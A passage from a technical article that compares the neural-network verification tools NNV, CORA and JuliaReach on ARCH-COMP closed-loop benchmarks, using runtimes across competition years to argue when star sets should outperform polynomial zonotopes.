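| Cruise control | 18.6 s / 2.6 s | 25.0 s / 5.7 s | 25.0 s / 4.7 s | 26.8 s / 3.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU | Not verified / 11.4 s | 22.0 s / 25.0 s | 19.6 s / 15.0 s | 25.0 s / 9.7 s |
| TORA, tanh | 77 min / 12.4 s | 2,149 s / 15.2 s | 282 s / 12.4 s | 63.5 s / 3.2 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | Not verified / 11.4 s | 4,074 s / 12.2 s | 411 s / 9.0 s | 118.3 s / 6.0 s |

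Between 2023 and 2025, NNV became about 34 times faster on TORA's tanh and sigmoid controllers, on the same server. CORA's lead over NNV fell from a factor of 333 to 20 on the sigmoid controller, but grew from about 4 to almost 9 on cruise control. CORA also became faster, most visibly on the quadrotor, where its time fell from 358 s to 30 s.

NNV was faster than CORA only twice among the instances for which both teams published times. In 2024, it falsified the airplane instance in 8.3 s, compared with CORA's 10.7 s. In 2023, it took 21.97 s on TORA with the ReLU controller. CORA computed and checked its reachable set in almost the same time, 21.94 s, but its total also included 3.1 s of random simulations. By 2025, CORA was more than twice as fast on this problem.

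NNV did not take part in 2026, so the most recent comparison is a year old. NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page had announced that it would, but Sasaki and colleagues list only CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach as participants. The page's other recent entries, such as a 2025 project on image segmentation, concern networks without a plant, so they add no closed-loop results.

### Why NNV needs so many pieces

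JuliaReach's results suggest that convexity is not the main reason for NNV's slow proofs. JuliaReach encloses the network's output in ordinary zonotopes, which are less accurate than the triangle relaxation on a single ReLU neuron. Yet in 2025 it verified two TORA controllers in less than half a second each, using a single starting box for each. NNV needed 768 pieces for the tanh controller, whose hidden layers use ReLU, and 384 for the sigmoid controller. On the single pendulum, JuliaReach used 12 boxes and NNV used 1,400.

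NNV's difficulty more likely comes from the conversion in every cycle than from convex sets being too coarse for these problems, which would have affected JuliaReach too. JuliaReach differs from NNV in keeping the original Taylor model of the state for the plant analysis. NNV's plant settings could also contribute. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues credit NNV's progress in 2023 partly to tighter plant sets over the control steps and partly to a faster but less accurate method for the network. These changes let NNV verify two more TORA instances than the year before.

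The result is the opposite for TORA's ReLU controller. NNV verified it in 25.0 s in 2025 with no reported splitting, while JuliaReach needed 240 boxes and 232 s. The triangle relaxation may matter more here because this controller, with 300 hidden neurons, is the largest ReLU network among the three TORA controllers. The tools also analyse the plant differently, and the specification is a wide box, which leaves more room for conversion errors.

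The competition therefore compares two complete methods, not just their set representations. CORA's method is clearly better on these benchmarks, but a program that kept star sets and their inequalities through the plant analysis might do much better than NNV. The loop with the cancelled quadratic term is a reason to expect this.

The quadrotor and the unicycle provide the strongest case for curved sets. On the quadrotor, CORA failed with straight lines but succeeded with quadratic polynomials. Triangles are tighter than bands around straight lines, and similar linear inequalities exist for sigmoid neurons, so the precision of a linked star set could fall anywhere between that of CORA's straight lines and that of its quadratic polynomials. The unicycle turns as it drives, which bends its set of positions like the arc above. But its starting set is small, and JuliaReach verifies it with 21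 boxes, so curvature helps there but isn't essential.

### Where star sets should do better

Star sets should have the advantage when the controller is a small ReLU network and the plant is linear in discrete time. The closest competition benchmark is VerticalCAS, whose ReLU networks are small and whose next state is a linear function of the current one once the acceleration is fixed. In 2025, NNV took between 3.4 s and 5.4 s per instance on it, while CORA took less than 0.2 s.

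These times are weak evidence against star sets. NNV took nearly as long on the instances it falsified as on those it verified, so much of the time is probably fixed overhead. CORA also used a separate algorithm for this problem. In each run, only the relative altitude is uncertain, by 4 feet, so the starting set is a line segment. Any of the set types discussed here can represent it exactly, and VerticalCAS can't show which is best.

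Cruise control also nearly fits star sets, with a ReLU controller, a plant that is linear apart from a little air drag, and a linear specification. NNV, CORA and JuliaReach all verify it, and NNV is the slowest. Docking has a linear plant, but its tanh network rules out exact analysis and its speed limit is not a linear inequality. NNV neither verified nor falsified it in any of the four years.

Star sets have a clear theoretical advantage for specifications with flat sides. Intersecting a star set with a polytope only adds inequalities, so the result is another star set, and a linear program decides whether it is empty. With polynomial zonotopes, a verifier has to rely on approximate checks and splitting. Even so, CORA could prove every specification that NNV proved in the four competitions, because an exact check at the end doesn't help if the set has already grown too large.

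Exact star sets can also describe the full set of counterexamples. Suppose that in the small network, outputs above 0.5 are unsafe. The branch with x ≥ 0 gives y = 0, which is safe. On the other branch y = −x, so the unsafe inputs are exactly those from −1 up to, but not including, −0.5. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list this as a feature of NNV for standalone networks. CORA's simulations find individual counterexamples, which show that a controller is unsafe but not how much of the starting set is affected.

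In competitions, even NNV's developers rely on random sampling and approximate star sets rather than exact analysis. According to NNV's page, the tool tries 100 random samples first and then the star sets, with two backup solvers for the linear programs.

The linear cruise control model of Tran and colleagues would be a fairer test for exact star sets because it requires no conversion between set types. It predates CORA's method for network controllers by two years, and the competitions from 2022 to 2025 used the version with air drag. How polynomial zonotopes would compare on the linear version is an open question.
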